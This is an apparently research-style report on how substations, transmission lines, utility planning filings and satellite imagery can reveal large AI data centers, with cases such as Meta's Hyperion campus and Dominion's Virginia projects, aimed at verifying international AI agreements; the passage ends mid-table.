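# Substations and Transmission Lines as Physical Evidence of Large Data Centers

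## How a data center is connected to the grid and what has to be built

A data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers and the equipment that powers and cools them. Those that train and run large AI models are now among the biggest single users of electricity. The research group Epoch AI tracks 99 of them. It puts the largest, Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, at 1,246 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment alone, and the next four at between 636 and 1,037 MW. A site drawing 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt (GW), uses about as much electricity as a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

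A large data center usually needs its own high-voltage lines, switches and transformers. Most of this equipment is outdoors, and in many countries it appears in published plans before construction. It has therefore drawn interest from people who want to find out whether a state has unreported AI data centers, a check that several proposed international agreements on AI would require. How much they can infer from the equipment depends on basic power engineering, starting with how electricity gets from a transmission line to a chip.

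### From the transmission line to the data hall

Electricity grids have two main tiers. Transmission lines carry bulk power over long distances at high voltage, in the United States mostly at 115 to 765 kilovolts (kV) and in China at 110 to 1,000 kV. Distribution lines carry it the last few kilometers to homes, shops and small factories, typically at 4 to 35 kV. Large data centers connect directly to transmission lines, according to *Large Loads*, a guide for grid engineers by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026). They expect most of the growth in demand over the next five years to come from data centers and other large plants of 500 MW to 1.5 GW each.

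If a suitable transmission line is nearby, the utility often cuts it and runs both ends into a new switchyard, which connects and switches lines of the same voltage and has no transformers. If no suitable line is nearby, or the nearest has no spare capacity, the data center needs a new line. Inside the switchyard, rigid conductors called busbars join the circuits. Circuit breakers cut off a faulty circuit within a fraction of a second, and disconnect switches isolate equipment so crews can work on it.

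A short high-voltage line then runs to the substation, where transformers lower the voltage to a "medium" level for the customer. The transformers are large, oil-filled steel tanks with cooling radiators on their sides. Meier and colleagues give 11 to 15 kV as the usual voltage on the customer's side, though some campuses use about 35 kV. The switchyard and substation often share one fence, and the transformers are then the easiest way to tell them apart.

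Medium-voltage cables called feeders run from the substation to the individual buildings, generally underground, so an outside observer can see where the power arrives but not which building each cable serves. At each building, smaller transformers lower the voltage to about 400 volts for the server racks in the data halls. The backup generators, usually diesel, connect on the medium-voltage side of these transformers. Many sites also have an uninterruptible power supply, a bank of batteries that powers the computers until the generators start. Meier and colleagues note that an AI training center can do without one if it regularly saves its progress.

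An Nvidia cabinet of 72 AI chips is a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts (kW), compared with about 10 kW for a rack in an ordinary data center, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. A few thousand of these cabinets together draw several hundred megawatts.

Dedicated grid works are the substations, lines and upgrades that a utility or developer builds mainly to serve one customer. At OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, they include two substations. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* records a 200 MW substation that dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024, early enough to serve the first of the campus's eight buildings. A second substation, of 1 GW, looked nearly complete in satellite images from January 2026 and complete by July. Meanwhile, the developer also installed gas turbines next to the data halls.

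Turbines like these are behind-the-meter generation, meaning power plants on the customer's site that supply it without using the public grid. They let a developer switch on a data center before its grid connection is ready, and in principle they could replace that connection. Epoch AI's *Methodology* still counts a nearby substation as a feature of nearly all large AI sites, on the grounds that even those that start on their own turbines almost always connect to the grid eventually. This generalizes from commercial sites, most of them American, and a government that wanted to stay off the grid might well accept drawbacks that a company would not.

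### Why the load needs high voltage

The power in a circuit depends on its voltage and its current. For three-phase alternating current, which large grids use, the formula is

S = √3 × V × I

where V is the voltage between any two of the three conductors, I is the current in each, and S is the "apparent power" in volt-amperes. Engineers usually count in millions of these, or megavolt-amperes (MVA). Too much current makes a conductor overheat and sag, so the practical way to move more power along one line is to raise the voltage. The table applies the formula to a current of 1,000 amperes, which is unremarkable for a transmission line.

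| Line voltage | Apparent power at 1,000 amperes | Usual role in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| 13.8 kV | 24 MVA | Distribution, and feeders within a campus |
| 34.5 kV | 60 MVA | Heavier distribution |
| 138 kV | 239 MVA | Transmission |
| 230 kV | 398 MVA | Transmission |
| 345 kV | 598 MVA | Long-distance transmission |
| 500 kV | 866 MVA | Long-distance transmission |

A data center that needs 300 MW (roughly 300 MVA) would draw about 12,600 amperes at 13.8 kV. An ordinary overhead distribution line carries perhaps 400 to 600 amperes, so the site would need at least 21 lines, all running at their limit. Local substations would rarely have that much power available, since many have a total capacity of only some tens of MVA. At 345 kV the same load draws about 500 amperes, which a single circuit can carry.

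Energy losses also favor high voltage. The heat a wire gives off rises with the square of the current, so a given wire carrying this load would lose 625 times as much energy at 13.8 kV as at 345 kV. Within the campus, builders accept medium voltage because the cables are short and they can lay dozens of them. A computing site of 5 or 10 MW can often run on an ordinary distribution line and may need no substation of its own.

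### Megawatts, megavolt-amperes and spare capacity

MVA and MW differ because voltage and current in an alternating supply do not always rise and fall in step. When they are out of step, some of the current merely shuttles energy back and forth between the grid and the customer's equipment. Megawatts measure the power that does useful work, and the power factor is the ratio between the two:

MW = MVA × power factor

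Manufacturers state a transformer's rating, the most it can carry, in MVA because all of the current heats the windings, whether or not it delivers useful power. A 100 MVA transformer at a power factor of 0.95 delivers 95 MW. Modern server power supplies contain circuits that keep the power factor high, so 0.95 or better is a reasonable assumption for a data center. An analyst who confused MVA with MW would be wrong by about 5 percent, which is small compared with the other uncertainties.

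Adding up the capacity of a substation's equipment will usually overstate the data center's load, because some of that equipment is there for redundancy. Grid planners follow the N-1 rule, which requires supply to continue if any one component fails. A large site therefore tends to have at least two incoming circuits and more transformers than its load requires. Its firm capacity is the power the substation can still deliver after losing its largest transformer or line, so three 100 MVA transformers give a firm capacity of 200 MVA.

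A data center's substation usually has enough spare capacity to carry the full load if one transformer fails, but perhaps not always. Planning standards mainly protect the wider grid, and a customer can often agree to a less secure supply for itself. A company serving paying users around the clock has little reason to accept that. An operator that only trains models and saves its progress regularly would lose some hours of work in an outage, and might prefer to run all the transformers in a three-transformer substation near full capacity.

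### From megawatts to chips

IT power is the power capacity of a data center's computing equipment alone. The substation has to deliver facility power, which also includes cooling, conversion losses and everything else on the site. The industry's standard measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total energy a facility uses over some period divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Meier and colleagues cite an industry average of about 1.56 and a figure of 1.09 for Google.

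Those are averages over time, but a grid connection has to be large enough for the hottest afternoon of the year, when cooling uses the most power. Epoch AI therefore uses a peak PUE, the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Its default is 1.2 for hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. Across the 99 sites that Epoch AI covers, facility power totals 20.4 GW and IT power totals 15.7 GW, a ratio of 1.3. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80 percent of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

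The IT figures are estimates. Epoch AI derives many of them from cooling equipment visible from above. Where it knows the number of chips, it multiplies that number by the power per chip. Epoch AI estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* that about 80 percent of such figures fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Because chips differ so much, computing capacity is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023. Epoch AI calculates a site's total by adding up the peak 8-bit operations per second of all its AI chips and dividing by 1.979 × 10¹⁵, the figure for a single H100.

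For data centers that use actual H100s, a useful rule of thumb is 1 kW per H100-equivalent. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses this rule when it equates 10,000 H100s with 10 MW. This figure is on the low side. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that a data center with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW per chip.

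Newer chips need less power for the same amount of computing. As of November 2026, Abilene has 824 MW of IT power for about 1.019 million H100-equivalents, or 0.81 kW each. Epoch AI assumes that its first building has about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips on 103 MW, or about 2 kW per chip, including its share of the servers and networking. That is more than an H100 takes, but each GB200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. Efficiency also varies between sites of the same age. Epoch AI's figures work out to 0.84 kW per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and 1.27 kW at Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana. Amazon fills its AI data centers largely with chips of its own design.

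These numbers differ for IT power and facility power. The 0.81 kW at Abilene is for IT power. Epoch AI's preferred estimate of facility power there is 147 MW per building, or 1,176 MW for all eight, which is 1.15 kW per H100-equivalent.

Suppose an analyst concludes that a substation can supply 300 MW. Dividing by a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4 leaves 214 to 250 MW for the computers. That would run 265,000 to 309,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene's efficiency, but only 169,000 to 197,000 at New Carlisle's. A country without access to the newest chips might fall below even the lower range. The conversion also goes out of date quickly, since chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 each year, according to a figure cited by Scher and Thiergart.

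### Why AI agreements would need to find undeclared data centers

Most detailed proposals for international limits on AI rely on controlling chips. States would declare where their chips are, and inspectors or monitoring devices would check what the chips do. An undeclared data center is one that a state has not reported even though an agreement requires it to. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that if such sites could exist undetected, the system would monitor only the computing capacity that states chose to show. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether a state might put data centers on the seabed to avoid detection.

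Monitoring electricity use is a common suggestion for finding large data centers. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, five include monitoring of power consumption and six include satellite surveillance. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list energy monitoring among five "national technical means", which a state can use without the consent of the state it suspects. The monitoring would rely on spies to obtain grid data or on devices to measure activity on the grid. Wasil, Reed and colleagues caution that coarse measurements may detect only large violations, and that a state could evade monitoring by masking a data center's consumption or placing the data center inside a power plant.

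Scher and Thiergart expect power use to be less helpful for finding data centers. They would rather track chips from the factory onward than search for buildings, because a state could spread one training run over many sites of about 5,000 chips, each using no more electricity than about 5,500 American homes. This argument is strong for small sites but weak for a campus of several hundred megawatts. They still favor monitoring data center construction alongside the chips.

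In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explicitly aim to rule out hidden data centers, but they rely mainly on security features in the chips, devices attached to the chips, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. They treat satellite images and open-source information only as supplements, because a determined state could get around them. They do want power measurements, but inside known data centers, to check how hard the chips are working.

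These proposals mostly discuss power consumption, and utilities hold the readings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore list utility cooperation as a requirement for power monitoring, whereas satellite surveillance needs nobody's consent. Transmission lines and substations indicate how much power a site could draw, which is less than a meter would reveal, but satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI already uses substations in satellite images, along with cooling equipment and backup generators, to tell AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

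## Reading regional transmission plans for large new loads

Utilities usually describe a large substation in public documents years before they build it. These documents include details that satellite images cannot show, such as the expected load and who will pay. In the United States, the details of one project are often spread across a grid operator's plan, a case before a state commission and sometimes a filing with the federal regulator.

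### Who publishes what, and when

A regional transmission plan is a grid operator's published list of the lines and substations that utilities in its area intend to build, with reasons and dates. PJM, the largest American operator, covers all or parts of 13 states and the District of Columbia, and divides its list into baseline and supplemental projects. Baseline projects fix violations of reliability standards, and PJM's board approves them. The February 2026 set came to $11.8 billion, including $4.8 billion for Dominion, the main utility in Virginia, according to Jaffe (2026), *PJM approves $11.8 billion transmission plan to serve growing load*. Supplemental projects are those a utility proposes for its own reasons, such as connecting a customer, and they need no board approval. Lines and substations dedicated to a data center normally appear among the supplemental projects.

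A utility presents each supplemental project in at least two open meetings, first the need and then the proposed solution. It must post its slides ten days before each meeting, and interested parties can comment for ten days after it. After a check for harm to the rest of the grid, the utility submits the project for inclusion in the regional plan.

MISO, whose territory runs from Manitoba to Louisiana, revises its transmission plan every year. The 2025 plan has 432 projects costing almost $12.3 billion, according to RTO Insider's *MTEP 25*. A utility whose customer needs service quickly can request an expedited project review instead of waiting for the next annual plan, and MISO publishes the results. MISO already had 43 such requests for the 2026 cycle, covering almost 14 GW of new load, before the 2025 plan had final approval.

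ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, publishes a running list of planned transmission projects. Texas utilities also need a certificate from the state's Public Utility Commission for major new lines, and their applications are informative. According to *Direct Testimony of Erik M. Guillot*, an application from Entergy Texas, which lies outside ERCOT, includes newspaper notices and letters to the state parks department and a Defense Department office. The ten-year forecast from Ireland's operator, EirGrid, gives transformer ratings and expected demand for individual stations, so a reader can compare successive editions and look for sudden increases.

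State certificate cases tend to contain the most detail, because the utility has to justify the project and opponents can demand documents. Filings about costs can be even more direct, because they can name the data center company. In November 2025, for example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, approved an agreement between the Pennsylvania utility PECO and Amazon Data Services on payments by Amazon (Orrick, *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies*, 2026).

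Outsiders have already used PJM's plans to identify data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists listed the projects in the 2023 and 2024 editions that data centers had caused, with the megawatts and cost of each. In one utility's territory, connecting 300 MW cost $35.4 million and connecting 360 MW cost $28.7 million.

### One entry, line by line

An analyst looking for large loads wants an entry to list the voltage, the number and rating of the transformers, the in-service date, the stated need and who pays. Few entries list all five. The table breaks down the entry for Atlas, a planned substation in Gainesville, Virginia, which Dominion (2026) presented to a PJM committee on August 4, 2026.

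| Line on the slide | Entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Need number | DOM-2023-0011 | Dominion registered the need in 2023. The number stays the same through later revisions, which makes it a good search term. |
| Previously presented | Local plan, February 2024 | The project had been public for almost two and a half years. |
| Project driver | Customer service | A customer's request started the project. |
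| Problem statement | New substation for a data center complex with a total load above 100 MW | Dominion gives the industry and the town but not the company. |
| Forecast load, 2028 | 70 MW in summer, 0 MW in winter | This is the first year only. The zero is presumably there because service starts after the winter. |
| Proposed solution | Two 230 kV lines of about 1,200 feet from the Gemini substation, a third line rerouted from nearby, and nine circuit breakers | The original design had four breakers, with room for six. |
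| Estimated cost | $52.9 million, up from $10.0 million | The substation accounts for $50.7 million. |
| In-service date | June 1, 2028 | This is two months later than the customer requested. |
| Project status | Engineering | Satellite images may not show anything yet. |

The 70 MW forecast is probably a poor guide to the site's eventual size. Dominion's planning rules do not allow the loss of two lines to cut off more than 300 MW of load. Dominion rejected a simpler layout for Atlas because losing the two lines that feed Gemini would have cut off both substations, which it expected to break the rule in future. So Dominion was planning for more than 300 MW at the two sites together, though the slide does not give Atlas's share. It also chose gas-insulated switchgear, compact switching equipment sealed in gas, because the site is cramped and it wanted room for further growth.

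The Atlas entry omits who pays and lists no transformers. Dominion's entries for data centers tend to list equipment only up to the high-voltage breakers. Its entry for Hibie Street, an ordinary neighborhood substation in Norfolk, includes both a transformer rating and a load forecast. Dominion (2025) presented that project in December 2025. The substation will have a single 84 MVA transformer, and Dominion expects its load to peak at 29.8 MW in ten years. At a power factor of 0.95, the transformer could deliver about 80 MW, or 2.7 times the forecast. The substation's firm capacity is zero because it has no second transformer. An analyst who inferred the load from the rating alone would greatly overestimate it, so the forecast is more useful when a plan includes one.

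### Signs of an unnamed large customer

A short double-circuit line that stops at a field, with no town beyond it, suggests a single customer that needs a lot of power and wants the supply to survive a fault. For a 300 MW data center in Ashland, Virginia, Dominion (2026) plans to cut an existing 230 kV line and run both ends about half a mile to a new substation called Slayden Creek, at a total cost of $26 million. Hibie Street, by contrast, gets one circuit tapped off a passing line.

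Load forecasts are even better evidence, especially when they jump at one location. Dominion (2024) expected a delivery point called Meteor to start at 12 MW and reach 239 MW in the summer of 2029. It also forecast that the load of a data center in Petersburg would increase from 70 MW to 300 MW. By contrast, Hibie Street's load grows by about 11 percent in ten years. An ordinary neighborhood's load doesn't grow twentyfold in a few years, so a forecast like Meteor's would stand out even if the utility gave no reason for it.

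The same reasoning works for a whole region, though less precisely. In PJM's *Dominion Data Center Alley Load Increase* (2022), forecast demand in Dominion's area grows by 3 percent a year with data centers and not at all without them. An analyst could infer from a regional forecast like this that large sites are coming, but not where they will be. All these figures are customer requests or utility forecasts, and the power eventually drawn can be much lower.

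Expedited review is another sign of a large data center. MISO's *Expedited Project Review Results and Recommendation* (2025) covers 11 projects with 2,350 MW of new load, of which two unnamed customers account for 2,000 MW. One is at Pontoon Beach, Illinois, where the utility plans a new 345 kV substation for $102.2 million by December 2028. The other is in Missouri, where a $98.8 million switching station is due a year later. The stated reason for expediting both is that engineering, procurement and approvals will take two or three years. Neither entry mentions data centers. Expedited review means little without a large new load, since the 11 projects also include repairs to an access road and work on an eroding tower foundation.

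Customer-owned substations are a further clue, because homes and small businesses do not own high-voltage transformers. Meta's campus in Louisiana has six of them.

### Meta's Hyperion campus in the filings

Entergy Louisiana, an electric utility, filed the first plans for what became known as Hyperion on October 30, 2024. The title of the case before the Louisiana Public Service Commission, the state's utility regulator, mentions only "service to a single customer for a project in North Louisiana". On an investor call the next day, *ETR Q3 2024 Earnings Call* (2024), executives referred to "the new customer" and said they had asked for a decision in September 2025 to suit the customer's timeline. The commission would not publish the application until about November 8, so Entergy put a public version on its own website.

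Entergy wanted to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, a 500 kV line and new substations, according to the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review*. For about five weeks before Meta announced the project in early December 2024, a reader of the filing could only have guessed the owner but could have inferred the probable type of site. Three new power plants for one customer suggest a demand of around 2 GW, and very few kinds of site need that much around the clock. A data center was the most likely explanation, although a very large aluminum smelter was conceivable. Someone checking for undeclared data centers mainly needs to know that a site is coming and roughly where, and the filing provided that about eight months before Entergy broke ground on the main substation.

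Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) gives the most exact description of the equipment. At the Smalling substation, Entergy will bring in an existing 500 kV line and install transformers that lower the voltage to 230 kV. Two new 30-mile 500 kV lines will connect Smalling to a new switchyard at Car Gas Road, near the existing Perryville substation. Eight 230 kV lines will run from Smalling to six customer substations on the campus. Entergy is also upgrading equipment at the Sterlington substation to carry at least 3,000 amperes, or about 2,600 MVA at 500 kV. If the new lines have a similar rating, either one could carry the whole first phase alone.

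Meta pays for Smalling, Car Gas Road, the six campus substations and the lines between them. Entergy can charge its customers generally for the Sterlington upgrade and for a separate 60-mile, 500 kV line from Mount Olive to Sarepta. The division of costs is therefore a fairly good guide to which grid equipment is dedicated to the campus, since a regulator has little reason to let a utility bill one company for equipment that everyone uses.

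Press reports differ on the lines, but most of the differences can be resolved from the filings. Switchgear Magazine described a single 100-mile line costing $1.2 billion and due in December 2026, but the settlement contains no such line. According to The Center Square, a news service, the $1.2 billion covers substations as well as lines, all at Meta's expense. A later fact sheet from Entergy Louisiana lists the two 30-mile lines as about 25 miles each, with a combined cost of $500 million for the lines and one substation, and completion at the end of 2027.

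Published cost figures for the Mount Olive line differ. Entergy Louisiana's *Select transmission projects* lists 58 miles and $358 million as of March 2026, while The Center Square reported that other customers would have to cover $470 million. The larger figure may include other upgrades.

The commission approved the settlement by four votes to one on August 20, 2025, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). Entergy Louisiana (2025) had already announced in June that it had broken ground at Smalling, a site of about 55 acres. Under the settlement, substations that the customer pays for do not need the commission's certificate, so an analyst who waited for the approval would have noticed the construction late.

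On March 25, 2026, Entergy applied to build seven more gas plants for the campus. The legal notice, Madison Journal's *Filing notice*, refers only to "a new customer" with a facility in northeast Louisiana. This time the customer stayed anonymous for two days, until the announcement reported in Blum (2026), *Meta orders 10 gas-fired power plants for its Hyperion AI campus*. *Direct Testimony and Exhibits* (Burgess, 2026) describes what Entergy wants to build. Burgess, a consultant, testified for two groups that want stronger protection for existing customers.

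| | First phase, filed October 2024 | Expansion, filed March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gas plants | 3, totaling 2,262 MW | 7, totaling 5,278 MW |
| 500 kV lines | Two of 30 miles and one of 60 miles | One of about 150 miles and one of about 90 miles |
| 230 kV lines | Eight lines to the campus substations | 20 to 30 miles |
| New substations and switching stations | Smalling, Car Gas Road and six on the campus | St. Landry and nine auxiliary 230 kV stations |
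| Lines that Meta does not fund directly | The 60-mile line | The 150-mile line, at $1.4 billion |
| Plants due in service | 2028 to 2029 | March 2030 to June 2031 |

The public version of Burgess's testimony omits the customer's demand, but the rest of the plan gives a rough idea of it. For the first phase, S&P Global found in MISO's published data a need of more than 2.00 to 2.25 GW, driven by a hyperscale data center. The plants' size alone could not confirm that figure. Entergy was therefore building about 1.0 to 1.1 MW of gas plant per megawatt of load. At the same ratio, the expansion's load would be 4.7 to 5.3 GW. This is a loose estimate, because the plants also count toward Entergy's general supply and the package includes three large batteries.

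It also fits poorly with S&P Global's figure of 5 GW for the entire campus, since the ten plants total about 7.5 GW. The 5 GW may predate the expansion or refer only to part of the load. Louisiana's regulators have not helped clarify this. In August 2026 the commission voted 3–1 against a judge's recommendation to allow subpoenas for Meta's figures on jobs and power demand, according to *Louisiana PSC kills ruling that would force Meta to turn over key* (McEwen, 2026).

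Under Entergy's supply plan, the new load would reach its full contracted level in September 2031, five and a half years after the application. Burgess lists uncertainty about this ramp-up among the gaps in the contract's protections for other customers. The commission plans to vote on the seven plants on December 16, 2026, and opponents have asked a judge to stop the vote (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote on Entergy's Meta gas*).

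### What the plans leave out

Companies can keep commercially sensitive figures out of public filings, and grid operators can withhold details that might help someone attack the grid, such as full network models. Entergy redacted Meta's demand but not the size of the power plants or the length of the lines. This is fairly typical of the American documents, which disclose the equipment but may omit the customer's identity and consumption. A government that controlled its own utilities could withhold all of this information.

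Upgrades that a utility justifies as general reliability work are harder to spot. Entergy's project list describes the Mount Olive line as supporting reliable operation and economic growth in North Louisiana and does not mention Meta, although Entergy sought approval for the line in the single-customer case. Its fact sheet on the two lines into Smalling mentions household electronics before the data center. MISO routinely does something similar. When its study of the Pontoon Beach load found that nearby 138 kV lines would overheat, it created a separate baseline reliability project to upgrade them. The new load does not appear in that project's description of need.

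These secondary works can cost more than the connection itself. In Virginia, a new delivery point called Wesbey Drive would have violated Dominion's 300 MW rule, so Dominion plans to rebuild about 19 miles of line for $115 million. It filed the rebuild under "Do No Harm Analysis" rather than customer service. A search for only customer requests would miss it, although the explanation on the slide mentions the new load.

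An unnamed large customer may also have nothing to do with computing. Entergy won approval for a 230 kV project on the west bank of the Mississippi based on roughly 5,000 MW of forecast new load, according to The Hayride's *Entergy commits $500M for new industrial loads in Ascension Parish*. The utility would not name the customers, but after the vote one commissioner talked at length about a Hyundai steel plant. From the planning documents alone, the project would have looked rather like another data center on the model of Hyperion.

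Small sites can leave almost no trace. One of MISO's expedited projects is a 20 MW data center that connects to an existing 69 kV substation at zero cost. It appears in the plan only because the utility chose to describe the load, and there would be no new transmission equipment to photograph.

Planned projects can also be canceled or delayed. RTO Insider reported that MISO approved only one competitively bid transmission project for its southern region and later canceled it. Delays are more common than cancellations. The customer at Slayden Creek wanted power in January 2026, but Dominion now expects to provide it in December 2029. An entry in a plan is therefore good evidence that someone asked for a large connection, but weak evidence that a data center will be running there on the stated date.

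### Federal rules on connecting large loads

The United States has no single federal procedure for connecting a large electricity user, which is partly why the documents vary so much. In October 2025 the Department of Energy proposed that FERC take authority over all large-load connections to the transmission system it regulates. FERC responded on June 18, 2026, by ordering six regional operators, including PJM and MISO, to justify or reform their rules. ERCOT is largely outside FERC's authority and was not among the six.

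Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not themselves change any operator's rules. The orders also did not change FERC's standard national terms for transmission service, according to Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center Large Load Interconnections* (2026), although FERC may still write a general rule. The operators had until August 17 to answer, or could ask for a pause to draft reforms, which would end by November 16.

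For readers of transmission plans, the most useful part of the PJM order is FERC's complaint about transparency. FERC suspects that PJM's rules do not make clear enough who must pay for network upgrades, according to Akin's *FERC Directs PJM Interconnection to Revise Tariff to Expedite Data Center Development* (2026). A reform could put on record who pays, which entries like the one for Atlas omit.

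Another recent change makes in-service dates less informative. In June 2026 FERC approved a scheme by SPP, the grid operator for much of the central United States, that lets large users connect before the necessary upgrades exist. They can take power for up to seven years if they accept that SPP may cut them off when the grid is short of capacity. A data center on these terms could be training models long before the lines planned for it are finished.

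## Finding substations and power lines in satellite imagery

Where a government publishes no transmission plans, an analyst can look for substations and power lines in satellite images. Images sharp enough to show individual transformers are too expensive to buy for a whole country, so most of the search has to use free, coarser ones. The analyst starts from a map of existing lines and power plants, compares free images from different dates to find fresh clearings, follows any new line to its end, and buys detailed images of that spot.

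It is unclear how well this works without a tip about where to look. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* questions whether ordinary satellite photographs can identify data centers from scratch, because the buildings may look too generic. Epoch AI usually starts from news reports and company announcements, and estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (90 percent interval: 30 to 79 percent). Epoch AI concentrates on the United States, so this figure doesn't show how many sites a determined search would miss. Searching for grid equipment also avoids part of the problem, because a yard full of large transformers is much more distinctive than a big white roof.

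### Starting from a map of the grid

The usual starting point is OpenStreetMap, a world map that volunteers edit. MapYourGrid, an initiative to add power lines to the map, estimates that OpenStreetMap covers 76 percent of the grid worldwide and 85 percent outside China. If China has between 20 and 30 percent of the world's lines, these figures imply that volunteers have mapped only 40 to 55 percent of the Chinese grid.

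Mapping can also stall. In the first half of 2025, the mapped lines of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) grew by 5 km, to 8,148 km, while Afghanistan's grew by 281 km, according to OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Organised Editing/Activities/MapYourGrid Initiative/Country overview*. The UAE had at least one 100 MW data center under construction at the time, so an empty area on the map is weak evidence that no line exists there. *Open grid data has a huge public benefit* explains that buried cables are mostly missing everywhere because volunteers map only what they can see above ground.

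Even in the United States, the map has gaps. *Building Power Grid Models from Open Data* (2026) found that 15 to 30 percent of lines in the 48 contiguous states had no voltage label, with fewer omissions at 345 kV and above. The map had only about half the official mileage of 765 kV lines. At most other voltages it had more than the official mileage, largely because the method counted some corridors twice.

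Mapped lines often stop short of the substations they serve. *SPARC* (2026), which models the European grid, linked substations that lay within 2 km of the same line. *Systematic Component-Level Characterization of Electricity Transmission Infrastructure for Space Weather Risk Assessment* (Bor, Oughton and colleagues, 2024) allowed a gap of 1.5 km in its model of the Tennessee Valley Authority's grid. Even so, 24 of the 84 sites in its main network were line ends with no substation on the map. A high-voltage line that ends without a mapped substation is a good place to check first for an undeclared data center.

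The United States government used to publish its own map through a program called Homeland Infrastructure Foundation-Level Data (HIFLD). The map covered 57,000 substations and 573,000 miles of transmission line, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Creating Foundation Electric Energy Infrastructure Data from Open Sources* (2023). In spring 2023, the Department of Homeland Security moved the substation data to a restricted site, HIFLD Secure, according to the Department of Energy's *Our Mission* page. Users now need credentials tied to homeland security work, and anyone outside the federal government also needs a federal sponsor.

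The department closed the rest of the public site in August 2025, according to NAPSG Foundation's *Navigating the HIFLD Transition* (2025). Volunteers saved much of the data. Data Rescue Project's *HIFLD Open Transmission Lines* is a copy of the line map from August 26, 2025, covering 69 to 765 kV, and Public Environmental Data Partners' *HIFLD Next* offers more than 400 archived layers. The substation layer was removed from the public site two years earlier, so these archives are unlikely to include a current version. Researchers have found substitutes. For example, *How Much of the United States Can Still Host New Hyperscale Data* (Janosov, 2026) uses substations from OpenStreetMap and lines from a dataset that the Fish and Wildlife Service publishes.

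### Looking for new clearings

Sentinel-2, a pair of European Union satellites, photographs the same place every five days, and anyone can download the images for free. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 meters. *Using Satellite Imagery for Data Center and Land Use Tracking* (2026), a Center for Progressive Reform training session for community groups, demonstrated a script that downloads images of one place from two periods. The script takes three to five minutes per site and can blend several images to remove clouds.

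The corridor for a 345 or 500 kV line is typically 45 to 60 meters wide, or about five Sentinel-2 pixels, and is easy to see where it cuts through forest. A large substation's yard is also visible. Smalling, the 55-acre substation for Meta's Louisiana campus, would cover about 2,200 pixels, but one of its transformers would fill only one or two. Software can do some of this searching. *Automated Linear Disturbance Mapping via Semantic Segmentation of Sentinel-2 Imagery* (2024) used it to map long, narrow clearings, such as those left by roads and pipelines, across 44 million hectares of Alberta.

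Power lines are easiest to find in forest, where utilities clear the trees beneath them. Farmers can usually grow crops under a line, and a desert has no trees to clear. Without a cleared strip, the analyst has to look for access tracks and evenly spaced tower foundations, each only a pixel or two across.

Many new connections have very short corridors. The lines to Dominion's Atlas substation in Virginia would be only about 37 Sentinel-2 pixels long, and those to Slayden Creek about 80. An analyst who searched only for long new corridors would miss both. Existing lines are therefore also worth checking for new rectangular clearings, and for places where the line has been cut and both ends led into a yard. Power plants are worth checking too, since a new line from a plant toward empty land needs an explanation.

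Epoch AI found one group of Amazon data centers in roughly this way. Its researchers read that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, looked over the county in Google Earth, and noticed a large area of freshly cleared land. They then matched the buildings to an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. But someone searching for an undeclared site might know neither the company nor the county.

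Coarse images are better for detecting a change than for identifying it. At Ajman in the UAE, where the developer Khazna was building a data center, a 10-meter Sentinel-2 image from October 14, 2024 showed the outline of the site and a dark line across it. From that image alone, an analyst might have taken the line for a road, a pipeline or a cable trench. A sharper image a month later showed that it was the start of a paved road.

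Radar satellites can help where clouds or pale ground make photographs less useful. They send out microwaves and record the echoes, so they work at night and through cloud. Steel towers reflect microwaves strongly, so on open ground a transmission line can appear as a row of bright dots. In a city the dots would disappear among the echoes from buildings. The Federation of American Scientists lists radar among the sensors that researchers have yet to assess for tracking data centers, so for now it is better suited to confirming a suspected line than to searching a whole region.

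### Following the line and buying sharper images

The next step is to follow the new line to its end. *GridTracer* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2021), which used images at 30 cm resolution, reports that a tower seen from above may show little except its shadow, and that the wires appear as thin light or dark streaks that fade in and out against the ground. Transmission towers are easier to find than distribution poles because they are up to 100 meters tall. Images taken when the sun is low help because the shadows are longer.

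The table lists the main image sources. Most of the resolutions come from the Energy Data Analytics Lab's *Distributed energy resource and infrastructure assessment using overhead imagery*, a Duke University slide deck. The fourth column is based on an assumed length of about 10 meters for a large transformer.

| Source | Resolution | Cost and frequency | Pixels along a transformer | What an analyst can see |
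|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | About 20 m | Free, every 6 to 12 days | Less than 1 | Large steel structures, even through cloud |
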